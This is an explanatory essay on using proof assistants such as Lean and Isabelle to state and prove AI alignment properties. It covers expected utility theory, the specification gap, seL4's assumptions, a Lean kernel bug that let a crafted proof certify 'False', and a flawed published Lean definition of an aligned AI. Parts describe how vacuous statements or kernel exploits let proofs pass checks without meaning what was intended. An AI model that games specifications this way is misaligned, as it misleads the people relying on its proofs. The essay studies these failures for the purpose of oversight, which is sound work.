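# Formal verification of AI value alignment with proof assistants: what can be proven about AI preferences

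## What a proof assistant checks and how a preference is written in one

Formal verification uses logic and computation to establish claims stated in precise mathematical terms. The claim may be a theorem about numbers, or it may concern a chip, program or network protocol that someone has described mathematically. According to the official tutorial for Lean, a widely used program for formal verification, there is no sharp line between the two cases, because once a system has been described mathematically, showing that it is correct becomes a kind of theorem proving.

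Value alignment is the problem of building AI systems whose aims fit what people want. Some researchers have tried to apply formal verification to it. They define, in a language a computer can check, what it would mean for an AI's preferences to respect a person's, and then try to prove things about that definition.

In the 2010s, the computer scientist Stuart Russell began to argue for AI that is "provably beneficial" to people, and his book *Human Compatible* (2019) brought the phrase to general readers. The only aim of Russell's machine would be to satisfy human preferences. It would start out uncertain what those preferences are and learn about them from what people do. One could then hope to prove that people are better off with the machine than without it. A later proposal, Guaranteed-Safe AI, has AI systems produce intermediate outputs that people can verify. In *Formally Scalable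 AI Oversight Through Specifications*, a talk on Atlas Computing's work, Miyazono describes using this approach to develop narrow systems with quantitative safety guarantees.

Anyone who wants a proof of alignment faces three questions: whether an alignment property can be stated mathematically, whether anyone can prove it of an idealised agent, a computer program or a trained model, and whether the statement means what its author intended. Software helps a great deal with the second question but very little with the third.

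### Definitions, theorems and the kernel

A proof assistant, or interactive theorem prover, is a program that checks definitions and proofs written by people or AI systems, step by step. The best known are Isabelle/HOL, Rocq (formerly Coq) and Lean, which Leonardo de Moura launched at Microsoft Research in 2013. Proof assistants prioritize checking, and every step must be justified by earlier theorems, definitions or axioms. Many other reasoning programs search for proofs and give up some reliability for speed.

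The user of a proof assistant writes a definition, then a theorem statement, then a proof. *Lean* (Freer and Subramanian, 2026), the notes of a lecture at MIT, gives a small example. It defines a number n as odd if there is some k with n = 2k + 1, and the theorem is that 3 is odd. The proof consists of the value k = 1 and a check that 3 = 2 × 1 + 1.

In Lean, a statement is a type, in the programmer's sense of a label such as "number" or "text" that limits what an object can be, and a proof is an object of that type. Checking a proof therefore means checking that an object has the type its author gave it. Lean's kernel, about 8,000 lines of C++, does this check, and the rest of the system does not have to be reliable. Most users build proofs with tactics, small programs that search for the missing steps. A tactic may have bugs, as may an AI system that writes proofs. According to Lean's reference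 manual, whatever a tactic produces still has to pass the kernel, so a faulty tactic leads to a rejected proof rather than a false theorem.

The kernel can be wrong too. In the release notes for 28 July 2026, the maintainers of Lean (2026) described a bug, found by Ramana Kumar, that let a malicious program get a proof of "False" past the kernel and so prove any statement. Nanoda, an independent checker written in Rust, did not share the bug, but Kumar showed that a single crafted proof could exploit both the kernel bug and a separate bug in Nanoda. The maintainers fixed the kernel and promised more independent checkers. *Lean4Lean* (Carneiro, 2024) presents a complete checker written in Lean itself, which runs 20 to 50 percent slower than the original, can recheck all of Mathlib (Lean's large community library), and comes with a proof that parts of the kernel are correct. Such an exploit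 takes deliberate effort, but the maintainers recommend the same level of checking for unreviewed AI-generated proofs as for malicious ones.

A more ordinary weakness is the axioms. Lean's logic has three standard ones: logically equivalent statements are equal, one may treat equivalent objects as a single object, and one may pick an element from any type that has one. Users can add others in a line of code, so they can assume what they want to prove. The command `#print axioms` lists every axiom a theorem rests on, including `sorry`, the placeholder for a missing proof, which Lean treats as an axiom. The blue check marks beside a proved theorem in the editor are not enough, because they appear even when an earlier theorem it depends on contains a `sorry`. An assumption that a formalisation adds to the standard foundations is called a project axiom, and a theorem that depends on one is only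 as credible as that axiom. For example, if a proof that an AI never deceives its user relies on an axiom that the AI is honest, the kernel has checked very little of interest.

### Structures

Lean also has structures, which are easy to mistake for results. A structure is a list of fields. The Lean tutorial's chapter *Structures and Records* begins with a point, whose fields are the coordinates x and y. Anything that supplies both is an instance.

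A field can also be a proof. *Inductive Types*, a chapter of Lean's reference manual, has a structure called `Palindrome` with two fields, a piece of text and a proof that the text is the same when reversed. The word "level" gives an instance, which is a witness for the definition, meaning a concrete example proved to satisfy it. The word "lever" gives no instance, because every field without a default value must be filled in and no proof exists for the second field.

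Declaring `Palindrome` proves nothing about any word, not even that palindromes exist. Lean also accepts a structure whose fields are a whole number and a proof that the number is smaller than itself, although that structure can have no instances. A theorem, by contrast, must include its proof.

Declaring a structure named `AlignedAI` specifies what someone would have to supply to show that a given AI is aligned under that definition, but does not show that any AI is. The name plays no part in the check, so renaming the structure would not change its instances. To assess a machine-checked definition of alignment, a reader needs to know what its fields require, whether anyone has built an instance, and what they built it from.

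### Lotteries and preferences

To state anything about an AI's preferences one needs a mathematical object to stand for them. The usual choice comes from decision theory, where an agent compares lotteries. A lottery is a probability distribution over a finite set of outcomes. Li (2025), in *From Axioms to Algorithms*, a formalisation of expected utility theory, defines it in Lean in two lines:

| Lean-style notation | Plain reading |
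|---|---|
| `def Lottery (X : Type) [Fintype X] :=` | For a finite set X of outcomes, a lottery over X is |
| `{ p : X → Real // (∀ x, 0 ≤ p x) ∧ ∑ x, p x = 1 }` | a rule p that gives each outcome a number, such that no number is negative and together they add up to 1. |

Suppose an AI can choose between two projects with three possible outcomes: a cure for a disease, a cup of tea, and ruin, a catastrophe from which nobody recovers. The careful project, p, leads to the cure with probability 0.2 and otherwise to tea. The bold project, q, leads to the cure with probability 0.5, to tea with probability 0.4 and to ruin with probability 0.1.

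Mixing two lotteries p and q with weight α gives a new lottery in which each outcome x has probability α·p(x) + (1 − α)·q(x). This is like tossing a weighted coin that picks p with probability α and q otherwise, then running the chosen lottery. Tossing a fair coin between the two projects gives the cure a probability of 0.35, tea 0.6 and ruin 0.05.

A preference relation specifies, for any two lotteries, whether the first is at least as good as the second. H is the human's relation and A is the AI's, so `H p q` means that the human finds p at least as good as q. This is weak preference. The human strictly prefers p to q if `H p q` holds and `H q p` does not, and is indifferent if both hold. If neither holds, the human cannot compare the two, a case that Li excludes with the completeness axiom. Li's axioms are fields of a structure rather than project axioms, so anyone who offers a particular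 relation as an instance has to prove that it satisfies them.

So far there are no numbers in the preferences. Expected utility brings them in. Give each outcome x a utility u(x), and the expected utility of a lottery is the probability-weighted average:

$$\mathbb{EU}(p,u) = \sum_{x} p(x)\,u(x)$$

Under the von Neumann–Morgenstern (vNM) theorem, first published in 1944, any preference relation that meets four conditions ranks lotteries exactly as some expected utility does. Suppose the human's utilities are 10 for the cure, 0 for tea and −990 for ruin, and the AI's are the same except that it gives ruin 0, which makes it indifferent between ruin and tea.

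| Lottery | Cure | Tea | Ruin | Human's expected utility | AI's expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| p, the careful project | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| q, the bold project | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 | −94 | 5 |
| Even mixture of p and q | 0.35 | 0.60 | 0.05 | −46 | 3.5 |
| Tea for certain | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| r, an almost certain cure | 0.99 | 0 | 0.01 | 0 | 9.9 |

The human's figure for q is 0.5 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 + 0.1 × (−990) = −94. The human strictly prefers p to q, and the AI strictly prefers the reverse. The human is indifferent between tea and r, while the AI would always choose r. Yet the two agree on every pair of lotteries that give ruin zero probability, so a test using only such lotteries would find no difference between them.

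An alignment property is a statement that relates H and A. The most direct is `∀ p q, A p q ↔ H p q`, which means that for every pair of lotteries, the AI ranks p at least as high as q exactly when the human does. The AI in the example does not satisfy this property, and the careful and bold projects are the counterexample. The property is easy to state, but stating it does not show whether anyone should want an AI that copies one person's ranking of everything, mistakes included.

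### The specification gap

The specification gap is the difference between the literal meaning of a formal statement and what its author meant. Freer and Subramanian call the danger of such a gap "specification risk". They note that a gap can arise when an author defines the wrong object, states a slightly different theorem from the intended one, or leaves out a condition. Lean's conventions can also mislead. For example, its derivative function returns 0 wherever no derivative exists. A general formula in Mathlib for the slope of a power of x therefore needs no conditions. The formula's proof is valid, but the formula gives the square root curve a slope of 0 at zero, where the curve is vertical.

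More checking cannot close this gap. For cases where somebody may be cheating, the most careful procedure that Lean's maintainers recommend is to rebuild the proof in isolation and compare the proved statement with a trusted copy that the user wrote beforehand. They note that this still assumes, among other things, that the copy contains no human error.

The seL4 microkernel shows how much a correct proof can leave open. A microkernel is the small core of an operating system that keeps programs apart from one another, and is unrelated to the kernel of a proof assistant. seL4's developers proved in Isabelle/HOL that its C code implements its specification. Heiser (2026) describes the result as "a very strong notion of freedom from implementation bugs", subject to some assumptions. The developers also proved a confidentiality theorem, which means that secrets do not leak.

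seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists the assumptions behind both results. About 340 lines of assembly code on ARM processors and about 1,200 lines of startup code must be correct, and the hardware must behave as the formal model predicts. For confidentiality, the model must also include every channel through which information can travel, but the developers write, "We know this not to be the case."

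Timing is one of the missing channels. Cock, Ge and colleagues (2014) measured it on seL4 in *The Last Mile*. Programs on one processor share a cache, a small store of recently used data. A sending program filled more or less of the cache, and a receiving program counted how many lines of memory it could touch in its next turn. The receiver could touch fewer lines when the sender had used more of the cache, so the count revealed the sender's activity. On one ARM chip with no countermeasures, the channel carried 2,400 bits a second. Partitioning the main cache and clearing other shared stores between turns reduced this to 25 bits a second, still enough in theory to leak a 1,024-bit encryption key in a little over 40 seconds.

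The measurement does not refute the theorem, because the theorem is about a model that leaves out leaks through timing. Someone who reads that seL4 "does not leak secrets" will take the words more broadly. Murray and van Oorschot (2018), in *BP*, counted over 8,300 web pages that mentioned seL4 together with terms such as "unhackable" or "bug free", though the project's own FAQ, near the top of the search results, explained why the proofs do not guarantee this. They compare a proof's assumptions to the fine print of an insurance policy.

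The proof was still useful because it meant thousands of lines of C code no longer had to be searched for bugs, and recent work on seL4 has gone into the parts it didn't cover. The notice for version 17.0.0 on seL4's *The world's most highly assured and fastest operating system kernel* thanks Anthropic for an audit that strengthened the parts of the microkernel outside the proofs' guarantees. kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes tests of a file-compression program that AI agents had written and proved correct in Lean. About 105 million test runs found no memory error in the program's own code, but they found one in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that every compiled Lean program relies on, and a crash in an unverified part of the program.

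That program also offers a clearer example of the specification gap. One of its main theorems is that, for any data under a gigabyte, decompressing the compressed version gives back the original. A "compressor" that returned its input unchanged would satisfy this theorem, because the theorem doesn't require the compressed version to be smaller.

Miranda (2026), in *Asking the Right Question*, is hopeful that people can catch errors in a formal statement by reading it. Fermat's Last Theorem has a very long proof and a very short statement, so a person who leaves the proof to the proof assistant's kernel has only the statement to check. Miranda expects this division of labour to let people oversee AI systems whose arguments they could never audit line by line, but adds that a wrong statement with a valid proof is worse than no proof. The experience with seL4 is less encouraging. Murray and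 van Oorschot report that Benjamin Pierce, a leading researcher in the field, needed about a person-week to understand seL4's main correctness theorem well enough to prepare two lectures on it.

Alignment is likely to be harder to read than either, because H and A have to stand for an actual person and an actual machine. Fermat's theorem is about whole numbers, and nobody disputes what those are. Miranda sees no reason in principle why values, or even love, could not be written in a formal language, but allows that knowing what a human wants may be inseparable from being human. *Formal Verification is Overrated* separates the properties one cares about, the specification, the implementation and reality, with a gap between each and the next. Somebody could repair the AI in the example and prove that A and H now agree on every pair of lotteries. The proof would be no help if the person would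 in fact never accept a 1 percent chance of ruin for a cure, since H would then be wrong about that person. It would also be no help if the running system chose its actions in some way that A does not describe.

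## Machine-checked theorems about rational preference

In the example of the two projects, three numbers represented all of the human's preferences and another three represented all of the AI's. The vNM theorem gives the exact conditions under which such numbers exist. People have proved it in both Isabelle/HOL and Lean, so it is a good example for examining how much a machine-checked theorem about preferences can establish about an AI.

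### The four axioms

The notation p ≽ q means `H p q`, p ≻ q means the human strictly prefers p to q, and p ∼ q means the human is indifferent between them. The axioms are conditions on all lotteries over a fixed set of outcomes.

| Axiom | Exact condition | Plain reading |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | For all p and q, p ≽ q or q ≽ p. | The person can compare any two lotteries. |
| Transitivity | If p ≽ q and q ≽ r, then p ≽ r. | Rankings carry over from one comparison to the next. |
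| Continuity | If p ≻ q ≻ r, there are α and β strictly between 0 and 1 with αp + (1 − α)r ≻ q ≻ βp + (1 − β)r. | Some mixture of the best and the worst of three lotteries beats the middle one, and another mixture loses to it. |
| Independence | For all p, q, r and every α with 0 < α ≤ 1, p ≽ q exactly when αp + (1 − α)r ≽ αq + (1 − α)r. | Mixing the same third lottery into both sides never changes a ranking. |

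Independence requires that a person who prefers a careful project to a bold one still prefer it when a coin toss decides whether the chosen project goes ahead. If the coin lands tails, everyone gets tea instead, whichever project was chosen.

The words "exactly when" in the independence axiom matter because the theorem would be false with a one-way arrow in place of the two-way arrow. Suppose an agent faces only two outcomes, a cure and tea, and cares only whether a cure is possible. It ranks all lotteries with some chance of a cure equally, and above certain tea. Its preferences are complete and transitive, and they satisfy continuity because it never ranks three lotteries in strict order. If it finds p at least as good as q, it still does after both are mixed with the same third lottery in the same proportions. Yet no utilities reproduce its preferences, since expected utility would rank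 a certain cure above an even chance of one. The agent violates only the other direction of independence. It is indifferent between a certain cure and an even chance of cure or tea, but when the half chance of a cure that both share is removed, it prefers the cure to tea.

Continuity rules out infinitely bad outcomes. Suppose a person compares the chance of ruin first and looks at the chance of a cure only to break ties. This person ranks the cure above tea and tea above ruin, but prefers tea to any mixture of cure and ruin, even if the chance of ruin is one in a trillion. These preferences satisfy the other three axioms but violate continuity. An AI that refuses every chance of catastrophe, however small and whatever the benefit, also violates continuity. An expected-utility agent can value ruin at −990 or at minus a trillion, but for any finite value it would accept some nonzero chance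 of ruin for a cure.

### How the proof works

*Expected Utility* (Denti, 2015), notes for an MIT course in microeconomic theory, gives a version of the standard proof, which constructs the utilities from the preferences. Suppose an observer knows how the human from the example ranks lotteries but not the human's utilities.

Because there are finitely many outcomes, completeness and transitivity guarantee a best one and a worst one, here the cure and ruin. If these are equally good, the person is indifferent between all lotteries, and a constant utility function represents their preferences. By independence, replacing any other outcome in a lottery with the cure never makes the lottery worse, so no lottery is better than a certain cure. Likewise, no lottery is worse than certain ruin.

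The lottery m(t) gives the cure with probability t and ruin otherwise. A higher t is always better. For example, m(0.8) is better than m(0.6). The cure is better than ruin, so by independence m(0.8) is also better than ruin. Playing m(0.6) is equivalent to a 75 percent chance of playing m(0.8) and a 25 percent chance of ruin. Replacing that chance of ruin with m(0.8) gives m(0.8) for certain, so by independence m(0.8) is better than m(0.6).

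Tea lies between m(0), which is ruin, and m(1), which is the cure. As t rises from 0 to 1, the person switches at some point from preferring tea to preferring m(t), and must be indifferent at that point. If m(t) were strictly better than tea there, continuity would give a mixture of m(t) and ruin that still beat tea. That mixture has a lower t, so the switch would have come earlier. If m(t) were strictly worse than tea, continuity would give a mixture of m(t) and the cure that was still worse, so the switch would have come later. The person in the example switches at 0.99, where they are indifferent between tea and a 99 percent chance of a cure with a 1 percent chance of ruin. An observer could find this number by bisection. Each comparison halves the range, so ten narrow it to less than 0.001.

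The proof takes this indifference probability as the outcome's utility, which gives the cure 1, tea 0.99 and ruin 0. Any lottery then reduces to some m(t). The careful project gives the cure with probability 0.2 and tea with probability 0.8. By independence, replacing tea with m(0.99) leaves the project equally good, and the result contains only the cure and ruin, with a 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.99 = 0.992 chance of the cure. Reducing the bold project in the same way gives a 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.896 chance of the cure. A higher chance of the cure is better, so the person prefers the careful project. Each sum is also the probability-weighted average of the project's utilities, so ranking lotteries by their reduced form is the same as ranking them by expected utility.

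### What the numbers mean

The careful project scores 0.992 here and 2 in the earlier table. Both are right, because multiplying the new utilities by 1,000 and subtracting 990 gives the old ones.

| | Scale from 0 to 1 | Earlier scale |
|---|---|---|
| Cure | 1 | 10 |
| Tea | 0.99 | 0 |
| Ruin | 0 | −990 |
| Careful project | 0.992 | 2 |
| Bold project | 0.896 | −94 |

The utility is unique up to a positive scaling and a shift, like temperature in Celsius and Fahrenheit. The person is indifferent between tea and m(0.99), so any utility v that represents the same preferences must satisfy v(tea) = 0.99 × v(cure) + 0.01 × v(ruin). Choosing v(cure) and v(ruin) therefore determines v(tea). In a second note, also titled *Expected Utility* (2015), Denti proves the general case by the same argument.

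Comparing two agents' utilities number by number is therefore a mistake. On the earlier scale, the human and the AI seem to disagree only about ruin, which has utility −990 for the human and 0 for the AI. When both agents' utilities are rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the AI's become 1 for the cure, 0 for tea and 0 for ruin, and the two seem to disagree only about tea. They actually disagree about how the gap between cure and tea compares with the gap between tea and ruin. A definition of alignment that required equal utility functions would depend on an arbitrary choice of scale, which is a good reason to write such definitions in terms of H and A.

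Denti includes, as a curiosity, a result that matters a great deal for alignment. Suppose the AI must follow the human in only one direction: whenever the human finds p at least as good as q, so does the AI. In Lean-style notation this is `∀ p q, H p q → A p q`. If both agents satisfy the axioms, this rule leaves the AI almost no room for preferences of its own. The human is indifferent between tea and m(0.99), so the AI must be too. If the AI's utility is 0 for tea and c for the cure, its utility for ruin must then be −99c. The human prefers the cure to tea, so c cannot be negative. If c is positive, the AI's preferences are identical to the human's. If c is 0, the AI is indifferent between all outcomes, including the cure and ruin, and still obeys the rule.

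### The theorem in Isabelle

*Von-Neumann-Morgenstern Utility Theorem* (Parsert and Kaliszyk, 2018) gives a complete proof of the theorem in Isabelle/HOL, with almost 2,400 lines and more than 120 lemmas. It defines lotteries and mixtures in the usual way, and a "rational preference" as a complete, transitive and reflexive relation on lotteries. It states the independence axiom as an "if and only if" condition.

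Their continuity axiom differs from the one in the table. If p ≽ q ≽ r, it requires some mixture of p and r, possibly p or r itself, to be exactly as good as q. This is equivalent to the standard form only given the other axioms. The switching-point argument derives the indifference from the standard form, and the converse relies on the fact that a larger share of the better lottery is always better.

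The continuity axiom is easy to get slightly wrong on paper. *A Computable von Neumann-Morgenstern Representation Theorem*, a philosophy preprint by Lopez-Wild, introduces it with weak preferences throughout but still requires both mixtures to give the best and worst lotteries positive probability. Suppose the worst and middle lotteries are both tea and the best is the cure. The axiom then requires some mixture with a positive chance of the cure to be no better than tea, so any expected-utility maximiser who prefers the cure to tea violates it. The author could not have completed a proof in Isabelle that expected utility implies continuity as written.

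Parsert and Kaliszyk's main theorem states that a relation on lotteries over a finite, non-empty set of outcomes is rational, independent and continuous if and only if there is a utility u such that p ≽ q exactly when p's expected utility is at least q's. The theorem also holds for infinite sets, but they did not formalise that case, and their proof uses finiteness to find a best and a worst outcome. To derive the utility from the three conditions, they follow roughly the route above, except that they first give every lottery an indifference probability, then prove that a mixture's indifference probability is the weighted average of its parts' probabilities, and only then obtain the utility of each outcome. For the converse, they show that ranking by expected utility implies each condition in turn.

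They also introduce each assumption only where a proof first uses it, and much follows from rationality and independence alone. Formalisation also exposed small gaps in the textbook treatment. The independence axiom is stated with the third lottery mixed in on the right. In a comment in *Neumann_Morgenstern_Utility_Theorem*, the file that contains the proof, Parsert remarks that the mirror-image lemma for indifference takes some work and appears nowhere in the literature.

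The same file contains an example of the specification gap. The comment above the theorem `is_linear` describes it as the proof that the constructed utility is linear, meaning that it averages over mixtures. The formal statement is weaker: for any given p, q and α, there is some function u with u(αp + (1 − α)q) = αu(p) + (1 − α)u(q). The function that is 0 everywhere satisfies this whatever the preferences are, so the theorem is vacuous, meaning that it holds trivially and excludes nothing its author meant to exclude. The main theorem is unaffected because it rests on an earlier lemma that proves the linearity of the constructed utility. But Isabelle accepted both statements, and someone who read only the name would have credited the wrong one.

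Parsert and Kaliszyk prove that scaling a utility function by a positive number leaves the preferences it represents unchanged, but they do not prove that the function is unique up to positive affine transformation. Li's Lean formalisation includes proofs of both.

### Additive preferences in Lean

The vNM theorem treats each outcome as a single item. Many real choices trade one good against another, and people who model them often assume that an outcome's value is the sum of separate scores for each good. Jingyuan Li, Ilia Tsetlin and Fan Wang published a paper on using lotteries to evaluate uncertainty in *Management Science* in 2026, and a Lean companion to the paper examines when such a sum exists.

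Suppose an AI ranks health projects by how much they benefit the young and the old. The numbers below show only the order of its ranking, with higher numbers for the projects it prefers.

| | Old: no benefit | Old: small benefit | Old: large benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Young: no benefit | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Young: small benefit | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Young: large benefit | 2 | 4 | 6 |

The AI always prefers more benefit to either group, whatever the other group gets. When only one group benefits, the AI ranks a small benefit the same for either group, and likewise for a large benefit. If the ranking came from adding a score for the young to a score for the old, a small benefit for the young with a large one for the old would have to tie with the reverse. The AI ranks the first higher, 5 against 4, so no such scores exist. The ranking violates double cancellation, a condition named for the step of adding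 two equations and cancelling the terms that appear on both sides.

The Lean companion proves that double cancellation does not follow from four more basic conditions: preferences are complete and transitive; if one level of a good is too much to make two options match and another is too little, some intermediate level makes them match; no difference in one good is infinitely larger than another; and comparisons of trade-offs are consistent. The proof uses a countermodel, an explicit preference relation that satisfies all four conditions but violates double cancellation. The table above is only an illustration and is not that countermodel.

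The companion follows a textbook theorem by Peter Wakker, which builds the numerical scale for the sums from the preferences themselves. The companion leaves that construction unproved and states the missing ingredient as a hypothesis, so its theorems have the form "if this input holds, then an additive representation exists". It also proves that the input holds whenever an additive representation exists, so the hypothesis excludes no case that the theorem is about. The same kind of check had earlier shown that a proposed axiom was unsound.

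The companion's public theorems use no `sorry`, and `#print axioms` shows that they depend on no axioms beyond Lean's three standard ones. (Two project axioms remain elsewhere in the code.) The command lists axioms but not hypotheses, so a person has to read a theorem's statement to check whether it assumes the hardest step. If the earlier no-deception proof took honesty as a hypothesis instead of an axiom, it would pass this check but establish no more than before. A hypothesis is still the better practice, because it is visible in the statement and anyone who applies the theorem has to prove it.

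### What follows for an AI

If an AI's preferences over lotteries satisfy the four axioms, the AI acts as if it maximised the expected value of some utility function. Lopez-Wild distinguishes two interpretations of this result. On the behaviourist view, preferences come first, and utility is a device that a third party can use to represent and predict the AI's choices. On the mentalist view, utilities are real states of the agent. The theorem alone supports only the behaviourist view, so the AI need not store the number 0.99 for tea anywhere.

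The Isabelle theorem also does not narrow down the AI's goal, because its right-to-left half shows that any assignment of numbers to outcomes yields preferences that satisfy the axioms. An AI with utilities of −10 for the cure, 0 for tea and 990 for ruin is as rational, in this sense, as the human with utilities of 10, 0 and −990. A proof that an AI satisfied the axioms would therefore be no evidence that it was aligned. It would make the AI easier to study, since an observer who knew which of n outcomes the AI ranked best and worst would need to measure only n − 2 indifference probabilities.

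Neither formalisation shows that a trained system satisfies the axioms. The axioms cover infinitely many lotteries, but a tester can ask about only finitely many, so one violation refutes the claim while a long run of passes leaves it open. The tester also has to decide what counts as the system's preference. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* recounts how economists such as Vilfredo Pareto came to hold that choices were the only secure foundation for judgements of utility. But a choice is a single event, whereas a preference relation ranks every lottery. If a language model picks the careful project under one wording and the bold one under another, somebody has to decide which answer goes into A before anything can be proved about the model's preferences.

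A proof that a utility function exists may still not provide a way to compute it. Parsert's construction picks each utility with `SOME`, an operator that returns a number with a given property but gives no method for finding it. With finitely many outcomes, bisection can find the utilities instead. Lopez-Wild points out that economists often work with infinitely many outcomes and that real agents, including machine-learning models, are presumably limited to what a computer can calculate. Lopez-Wild therefore suggests asking when an agent maximises a utility that a program could compute.

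### Must capable agents satisfy the axioms?

Some people hold that any sufficiently capable agent will come to satisfy the axioms. If so, one could apply the theorem to advanced AI without testing every comparison. One defence appeals directly to the axioms. As Lopez-Wild describes it, if each axiom is a plain requirement of rationality, then so is maximising expected utility, because it follows from the axioms. *Math appendix for: "Why you must maximize expected utility"* derives the axioms as a corollary of another theorem.

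A more practical defence is the money pump. Suppose an agent prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice and juice to tea, and will pay a penny for each swap it likes. After three swaps with a trader, it has the drink it started with and three fewer pennies. The agent, its developers or its competitors would have reason to get rid of these circular preferences.

This argument is persuasive against cycles but much weaker against incomplete preferences. Denti notes that a set of utilities can represent incomplete preferences, with p ≽ q only if every utility in the set agrees. If the set contains the human's utilities and the AI's from the earlier example, both rank the careful project above tea, 2 against 0, but they disagree about careful against bold, so an agent with this set cannot compare the two projects. A trader might persuade it to swap the careful project for the bold one, and then the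 bold one for a watered-down careful project with a 0.1 chance of the cure and otherwise tea. The agent cannot compare the options in either swap, yet it ends up with something worse than it had. It can protect itself by never accepting an option worse than one it has already given up, which requires memory but not a complete ranking. Lopez-Wild reports two other objections to completeness: holding preferences over every possible gamble may be too demanding for any real mind, and some options may be incommensurable.

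Transitivity is also open to question, though it looks safer. Denti gives the example of a person who is indifferent between any two sums of money that differ by less than some tiny amount. Transitivity would make this person indifferent between nothing and a billion dollars. Agents that can't distinguish very similar options will tend to violate the axiom somewhere along such a chain of small differences.

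Rival theories drop the independence axiom more often than any other. Many people violate it in the choices that Maurice Allais devised, and the philosopher Lara Buchak has developed an alternative in which an agent may give extra weight to unlikely but very bad outcomes. The usual arguments from exploitation do not support the continuity axiom, so they give no reason to think that a capable AI would abandon an absolute refusal to risk ruin.

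*Three key problems with Von-Neumann Morgenstern Utility Theory* (2022) takes the position that the theory is useful but too idealised a model for a general-purpose agent, which seems about right for AI. Failures of the axioms are likely to cost a narrow trading program money because it has a fixed list of outcomes and repeatedly faces the same sorts of gamble, whereas a general assistant has no such list and faces more varied choices.

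Whether capable agents satisfy the axioms also depends on how one describes the outcomes. The agent that goes around in circles has no cyclic preferences if "tea in place of coffee" and "tea in place of juice" count as different outcomes. With fine enough descriptions, any behaviour maximises some utility function, since one can assign 1 to the exact course of events that the agent brings about and 0 to every other. The claim that capable agents satisfy the axioms is then true, but broken agents satisfy them too, so it gives no basis for predicting what either will do. With coarser descriptions, the claim can support predictions and can be false. In a proof assistant, the author chooses how finely to distinguish outcomes when declaring the set X, before stating any axioms.

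## A published Lean definition of an aligned AI, clause by clause

Li's May 2025 formalisation of expected utility theory includes a Lean structure named `AlignedAIPreferences`, which lists the conditions an AI's preferences must meet for the AI to count as aligned with a human. The *Jingyuan Li* page on CitEc, an index of economics citations, lists no works that cite the paper. The definition is short enough to test by hand. One clause is vacuous, another is reversed, and an axiom in the code that follows contradicts itself.

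The structure takes a finite set X of outcomes and a predicate, `isCatastrophic`, that marks some of them as catastrophes. Its fields appear below in slightly simplified notation, where A is the AI's preference relation and H is the human's.

| Field | Lean-style notation | Plain reading |
|---|---|---|
| Everything in `PrefRel X` | | A satisfies Li's versions of the vNM axioms. |
| `humanPrefs` | `H : Lottery X → Lottery X → Prop` | H is some relation between lotteries. |
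| `deferencePrinciple` | `∀ p q, (∀ r, H p r → H q r) → A p q` | If q is at least as good for the human as everything that p is at least as good as, the AI finds p at least as good as q. |
| `safetyConstraint` | `∀ p x, isCatastrophic x → p x > 0 → ∃ q, A q p` | If p gives a catastrophe any positive probability, there is a q that the AI finds at least as good as p. |
| `utilityFn` | `u : X → Real` | Each outcome has a utility. |
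| `utility_represents` | `∀ p q, A p q ↔ EU p u ≥ EU q u` | The AI ranks lotteries by expected utility. |

The deference clause, `deferencePrinciple`, ties the AI's preferences to the human's. Li intends the safety clause, `safetyConstraint`, to rule out catastrophic outcomes. According to Li, the safety clause establishes "provable upper bounds on catastrophic outcomes", the deference clause demonstrates how to derive an AI's preferences from a human's, and the definition as a whole provides machine-checked guarantees. The printed listing declares the structure but proves no theorem about it, so any guarantee depends on what the fields require.

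The last two fields are harmless. In the appendix, Li describes `utility_represents` as proving that a utility function represents the AI's preferences, but a field only requires whoever builds an instance to supply the proof. If the vNM theorem holds, any AI that satisfies the axioms has such a utility function anyway.

### Continuity and the indifferent AI

Because the structure extends `PrefRel`, an AI has to satisfy Li's axioms before the clauses about humans and catastrophes apply. The completeness and transitivity axioms are standard. Li splits independence into one axiom for strict preference and one for indifference, and proves that together they are equivalent to the usual two-way version.

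Continuity differs from the standard form, which *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* (2026) also uses. The standard axiom applies only when p ≻ q ≻ r. Li's version draws the same conclusion, that one mixture of p and r beats q and another loses to it, whenever p ≽ q ≽ r and p ≻ r. It therefore also covers the case in which q ties with p or with r, and there the conclusion is impossible:

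1. Suppose the AI strictly prefers some lottery p to some lottery r, say a certain cure to certain ruin.
2. Let q be p itself. By completeness p ≽ p, so the premises p ≽ q ≽ r and p ≻ r all hold.
3. Continuity now supplies an α below 1 with αp + (1 − α)r ≻ p. Some gamble between the cure and ruin is strictly better than the cure for certain.
4. Independence implies the opposite. Start from p ≻ r and mix p into both sides, giving it weight α. The left side becomes (1 − α)p + αp, which is just p, and the right side becomes (1 − α)r + αp. So p ≻ αp + (1 − α)r.
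5. The results of steps 3 and 4 cannot both hold, so the AI does not strictly prefer any lottery to any other.

An AI with no strict preferences is, by completeness, indifferent between all lotteries. Total indifference satisfies the axioms because continuity and the strict half of independence never apply to it, and the other conditions hold trivially. So for any set of outcomes, exactly one preference relation meets Li's axioms as printed.

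Li proves the fact in step 4 as a lemma, so the contradiction was easy to derive. It also appears in the paper's own account of the theorem. One lemma states that if p ≽ q ≽ r and p ≻ r, there is a unique weight at which a mixture of p and r ties with q, and its proof always finds a weight strictly below 1. The theorem then uses these weights as utilities and assigns 1 to the best outcome, so the unique weight for that outcome must be both 1 and less than 1. Lean accepts both statements because they assume a strict preference, and under these axioms there are none.

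Li prefers this version of the axiom to one that asks for a mixture exactly as good as q, partly because restricting α and β to values strictly between 0 and 1 avoids "boundary cases where the mixture becomes trivial". But an axiom with weak premises needs those cases, because if q ties with p, the only mixture that matches q is the trivial one that is all p. In Li's numerical example, three lotteries give the better of two outcomes with probability 1, 0.6 and 0, and mixtures of the first and last with weights 0.7 and 0.5 fall on either side of the middle one. The example works because it assumes the strict ordering p ≻ q ≻ r, which the axiom does not.

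Lopez-Wild's continuity axiom also failed on a tie, but that axiom was only on paper. Here the faulty axiom was in a proof assistant, which cannot detect that an author meant a set of axioms to describe more than one agent.

The only AI that satisfies `AlignedAIPreferences` as printed is therefore indifferent between the cure, tea and ruin. It satisfies the definition for any H and any choice of catastrophic outcomes, because both clauses end in a statement of the form `A p q`, which is always true for this AI. A constant utility function fills the remaining fields.

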